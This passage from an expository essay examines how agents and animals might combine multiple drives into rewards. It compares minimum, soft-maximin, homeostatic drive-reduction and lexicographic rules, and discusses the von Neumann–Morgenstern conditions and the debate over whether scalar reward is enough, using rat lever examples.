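Mertens and colleagues add a third criterion, which applies the rule at every moment and then adds up the results. If the rat eats 10 units of food and drinks 10 of water a minute later, the total is 0 + 0, although the rat ends up with 10 of each. This would be a bad way to judge meals, but it makes sense for injuries, because many light bumps to a car don't do the same harm as one violent crash.

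Several of these timescales can matter at once. In another of their examples, three employees take turns at tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. The most skilled employee absorbs a dose of about 17.5 on each day spent on the most dangerous task, which is safely below 25, the middle of the danger range for a single day. But 30 such days add up to 525, well above the monthly figure of 400. Mertens and colleagues report that different criteria lead to different work schedules and argue that existing methods can't optimise for all the timescales together. Animals presumably face the same problem, since a rat can make up for a small meal later in the day but can't make up for a burn by standing on a cold floor.

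### What the learner has to remember

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that an agent that receives only a combined reward can pursue expected scalarised return (ESR) but not scalarised expected return (SER). Even to pursue ESR, the agent needs to remember what it has already had. A rat that has eaten 10 units of food gains nothing from more food and a lot from water, and the reverse is true of a rat that has drunk 10 units of water. If both rats are in the same place, a value stored for the place alone can't be right for both.

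*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why nonlinear rules are mathematically difficult for temporal-difference learning, which adds the current reward to the discounted value of what follows. Under a nonlinear rule this addition is invalid, because the value of the next meal, for example, depends on the meals before it.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe a solution in which something outside the agent keeps a running total for each objective and gives one combined reward at the end. They object that such rare rewards would slow learning, but the agent does not always have to wait. The reward after each step could be the change in the smaller total. The rat would get 0 for 10 units of food and then 10 for 10 units of water. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the single reward it would have received at the end. The rat still needs the running totals as part of its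 situation, but hunger and thirst already give an animal much of this information.

Byrnes's model of the brain includes both combining before averaging and averaging before combining. Suppose the hardwired rule F takes the smaller of food and water. The valence guess learns from verdicts. If these follow each actual delivery, they are 0 for every press of the gamble lever and 3 for every press of the sure one, and the guess settles on those values. But when the Steering Subsystem overrides the guess for the gamble lever, it applies F to the scorecard's predictions of 5 food and 5 water and sets the valence at 5.

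The animal would therefore prefer the sure lever in defer mode and the gamble in override mode. Under the minimum rule, this disagreement is permanent, even though the learned guess and the hardwired circuitry both work properly and the animal's needs haven't changed. The two modes would eventually agree if F were a weighted sum with fixed weights and the animal had learned enough. Byrnes doesn't propose the minimum rule for F, but any rule that isn't a weighted sum would raise the same issue.

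### Distance from a set point

Animals probably don't use a strict minimum, but the theory that a meal's reward is the amount by which it reduces a drive is also nonlinear. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for the overall drive, D, of an animal with several needs:

D = ( |x₁|ⁿ + |x₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

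Each x is the gap between one bodily level, such as blood sugar, and its set point. The numbers m and n determine how strongly large gaps dominate, and if both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward is then:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for an animal with two needs is:

D = √(x⁴ + y⁴)

Suppose a rat is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water. Its drive is √(256 + 1), or about 16.03. One unit of food reduces the food gap to 3 and the drive to √82, or about 9.06, so the reward is about 7.0. One unit of water instead reduces the water gap to 0 and the drive to 16, so the reward is about 0.03.

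If the same rat weren't hungry, the water would reduce its drive from 1 to 0 and give a reward of 1. Hunger makes the drink almost worthless, although the rat is just as thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 partly to get this effect. They cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

The relative value of food and water in this model depends on the shape of the drive function and the current state of the body. For the first full unit, food is worth over 200 times as much as water. For very small amounts, the ratio is that of the two slopes of D, 4³ to 1³, or 64 to 1. Reward Bases could imitate the model at that scale by using these slopes as its drive weights, but no list of weights works for amounts of every size. For a whole meal, the slopes would give the wrong value, because the fourth unit of food reduces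 the drive by only about 0.4.

The model also explains risk aversion. If a rat is 4 units short of food and not thirsty, its drive is 4², or 16. A guaranteed 2 units of food reduces the drive to 4, for a reward of 12. A gamble with equal chances of 4 units or nothing gives a reward of either 16 or 0, for an average of 8. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent chose between two compartments with equal average payoffs and learned to prefer the less risky one.

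That agent learned from the drive reductions it experienced, so it applied the drive function to each outcome and then averaged the results. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version that learns to predict the outcome of each action and applies the drive function when it chooses. This version could change its choices as soon as its needs changed, as the rats in the salt experiment did. But if it predicted only the average amount, it would expect 2 units from both options and value both at 12, so it would lose the first agent's caution.

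Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points, because reward is a reduction in that distance. They also show that the discounting is essential. Without it, the rewards and punishments along the way cancel out, and the total depends only on the body's starting and final states. An animal that nearly starved and then recovered would receive the same total reward as one that stayed healthy throughout.

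In the model, the brain can't immediately measure how food affects the body, so it estimates the effect from taste. This fits an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered directly to the stomach, even though both relieved thirst. Relying on taste could also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes like food but has no calories. The drive function may be a hardwired rule about bodily needs, but its inputs are innate signals that can be wrong.

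*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later applied the theory to salt appetite, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* later applied it to eating over longer periods.

### Softening the minimum rule

An agent that always protects its worst-served objective may end up doing nothing if it has dozens of objectives, because almost any action will make at least one of them slightly worse. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) looked for less strict rules that still prioritize avoiding losses.

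Their most successful rule transforms each value separately and then adds the results. A positive value x becomes ln(x + 1), and a negative value becomes 1 − e^(−x). A gain of 3 therefore counts as about 1.4, and a loss of 3 counts as about −19.1.

Suppose an action would change three objectives by 5, 5 and −1. The strict minimum is −1, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. The softer rule gives 1.79 + 1.79 − 1.72 = 1.86, so the agent acts. If the loss were 3 instead of 1, the total would be about −15.5 and the agent would do nothing.

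Smith and colleagues tested their rules in four small grid worlds. In one, the agent delivers bottles and loses points for any it leaves on the floor. An agent using the softer rule learned faster than one using an existing method that first satisfies a safety threshold and only then pursues the main task. Smith and colleagues applied their rules to the agent's learned predictions but note that the same formulas could apply to the reward at each time step.

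That choice matters in the example of the rat's two levers. For the drive function, the rat starts 10 units short of both food and water.

| Rule | Gamble, averaging first | Gamble, combining first | Sure 3 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Smaller of the two | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Softer rule | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Reduction in drive | 106 | 41 | 72 |

Under all three nonlinear rules, the rat prefers the gamble if it averages first and the sure lever if it combines first, so the reversal is not specific to the minimum rule.

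### Strict priority

Some rules don't trade one need against another. Under strict priority, a rat might compare two options by pain first, and consider food only if the two are equally painful. Mathematicians call this lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words by the first letter that differs.

This rule ranks every pair of options, but if pain and food can vary continuously, we can't give each option a real number so that better options always get higher numbers. Suppose we could. At any given level of pain, more food would mean a higher number, so each level of pain would take up a stretch of the number line. The stretches couldn't overlap, because every less painful option beats every more painful one. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains. But a continuous range has more levels of pain than there are fractions, in the sense in which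 mathematicians compare infinite sets, so the levels can't all have separate stretches.

If pain comes in whole units and food never exceeds 99 units, the single score food − 100 × pain ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as strict priority, but it fails for risky ones. A 1-in-1,000 chance of one unit of pain lowers the average score by only 0.1, so the rat would accept that risk for one more unit of food. Under strict priority it would refuse. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million would make the acceptable risk much smaller but wouldn't eliminate it.

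Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain exactly what goes wrong. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions on an agent's preferences among gambles. If the preferences meet all four, and only then, the agent behaves as though it were maximising the average of a single number:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two gambles.
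- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it mixes two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion, its preference between them doesn't change.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Strict priority breaks Continuity. Let A be a large safe meal, B a small safe meal and C a serious injury, where avoiding injury has strict priority over food. A gamble between A and C is worse than B if there is any chance of C and better than B if there is none, so there are no odds at which the gamble and B are equally good.

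In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences meeting the other three conditions correspond to a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to agents that act over many steps. If only one kind of outcome is so bad that no chance of it is acceptable, two numbers are enough: the probability of avoiding it and the average value of everything else.

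They also prove that, under a condition much like ordinary discounting, such an agent always has a fixed policy that is best from every starting point and involves no random choices. This isn't true of an agent with a limit on risk. Suppose a rat wants as much food as possible while keeping its chance of a shock at or below 10%. One path gives 10 units of food with a 20% chance of a shock, and another gives 4 units safely. The rat's best policy is to choose between them by tossing a coin, which gives an average of 7 units and exactly a 10% chance of a shock.

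Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that situations where objectives can't be traded off may be uncommon. A rat that put safety strictly first would almost never leave its burrow to eat, because food would matter only when two options were exactly equally dangerous.

### Whether scalar reward is enough

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a scalar reward. In one example, an agent gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and set up a company.

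They accepted that an agent can have many objectives but thought a scalar could represent them, for example as a weighted combination. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall Sutton taking a stronger position in 2015, when he told them after their talk on the subject that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents need vector rewards. They first argue that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose a rat can have 10 food and no water, 10 water and no food, or 4 of each. If the weights on food and water add up to 1, at least one of the extreme options scores 5 or more, while the balanced option scores 4. No weights make the rat choose the balanced option, although the minimum rule would.

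This is a sound objection to weighted sums, but not to scalar rewards in general. A designer could give a reward of 4 for the balanced option and 0 for each of the others. The point about strict priority is stronger, because no single number can represent it when the options vary continuously.

A single reward signal can combine pain and hunger, even though pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. A value function compares rewards that arrive at different times, so a scalar learner can learn to deal with a thorn before eating. The difference in urgency therefore doesn't support their biological argument that one signal couldn't combine the two. They also point out that a scalar is just a vector with one entry. This makes vectors more general, but an agent might never need the extra generality.

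Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises only reproductive fitness, but reply that it has produced animals with many separate objectives, none of which has to represent reproduction. Both sides could therefore be partly right, because a process with one overall measure of success might create a learner that uses several.

Much of the rest of their case is about changing goals quickly and explaining decisions. Separate predictions can help with both, whether or not the combination rule is a weighted sum.

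### Byrnes's objection

When Smith and colleagues presented their work online, Byrnes asked whether it was really a new kind of learning. If an agent calculates a vector of values V and then applies a rule S to it, he argued, one could call this ordinary single-objective learning with S(V) as the objective. He likes separate values for other reasons, because people can inspect them and change the rule immediately. Smith replied that the agent combines its objectives when it selects an action, and that he would accept Byrnes's description only if the agent combined them when it received a reward.

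In the gamble, Byrnes is right if the rat combines the two amounts within each outcome before averaging. The rat can then treat the smaller amount in each outcome as an ordinary reward and maximise its average, so it has a single objective computed from two inputs.

If the rat averages food and water separately before combining them, S(V) is still a single number that determines its choice, but it isn't the average of any reward. Under the minimum rule, the rat values 10 food alone at 0 and 10 water alone at 0, but values an even chance of one or the other at 5. It therefore prefers the gamble to either of its possible results. No reward for outcomes could produce this preference, because the average of two rewards can't be higher than both of them.

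This preference violates Independence. The rat is indifferent between food alone and water alone, so Independence requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with food alone. But mixing food with food gives food for certain, worth 0, while mixing water with food gives the coin toss, worth 5.

Abel and Ho restate a 2023 theorem by Michael Bowling and colleagues that generalizes the test. A reward that depends only on the latest experience can represent an agent's preferences among policies if and only if those preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth about time. The fifth is roughly that a one-step delay shrinks the difference in value between any two futures by the same factor.

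The table below shows the results of applying the four original conditions to rules for combining drives. It assumes that outcomes can be risky and that the agent's situation includes whatever it needs to remember.

| How the agent combines its drives | Condition it breaks | Can one reward produce the same choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | None | Yes |
| Minimum of each outcome, then average | None | Yes |
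| Minimum of the average predictions | Independence | No |
| Strict priority | Continuity | No |
| Majority vote | Transitivity, in some cases | Not in those cases |

Majority votes can form a cycle, as they did when three drives ranked three passages differently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains why no scalar reward can fit such a cycle. Each majority preference requires a positive difference in reward, but the three differences around the cycle must add up to zero.

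The assumption about memory is important because a reward that depends only on the current state sometimes can't separate good policies from bad ones. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 proof of this by Abel and other colleagues.

For example, suppose a rat passes two forks on every outing and can choose food or water at each. The only good policies are those that include both. Let F₁ and W₁ be the rewards for food and water at the first fork, and F₂ and W₂ those at the second. The mixed diets earn F₁ + W₂ and W₁ + F₂, while the others earn F₁ + F₂ and W₁ + W₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the mixed diets can't both earn more than both of the others. They can if the rat's state at the second fork includes how hungry and thirsty it is, because the reward there can then depend on its first choice.

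A scalar reward can therefore express more than its critics sometimes suggest, as long as the learner keeps track of its needs. But in their own survey of ways to represent goals, Abel and Ho rate strict priority, limits on risk and aiming for "good enough" as more expressive than an ordinary scalar reward.

Researchers could test whether animals violate the Independence condition. They could offer a hungry and thirsty rat three levers, one that always gives food, one that always gives water and one that gives either at random. A rat that computes a combined reward for each outcome and then averages across outcomes should never strictly prefer the random lever to both of the others, but a rat that averages its predictions of each reward first and then applies the minimum rule should. The rat would have to make only one choice per session and return to the same levels of hunger and thirst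 before the next. Otherwise it could collect both food and water over several presses, and either kind of rat could reasonably prefer the random lever.
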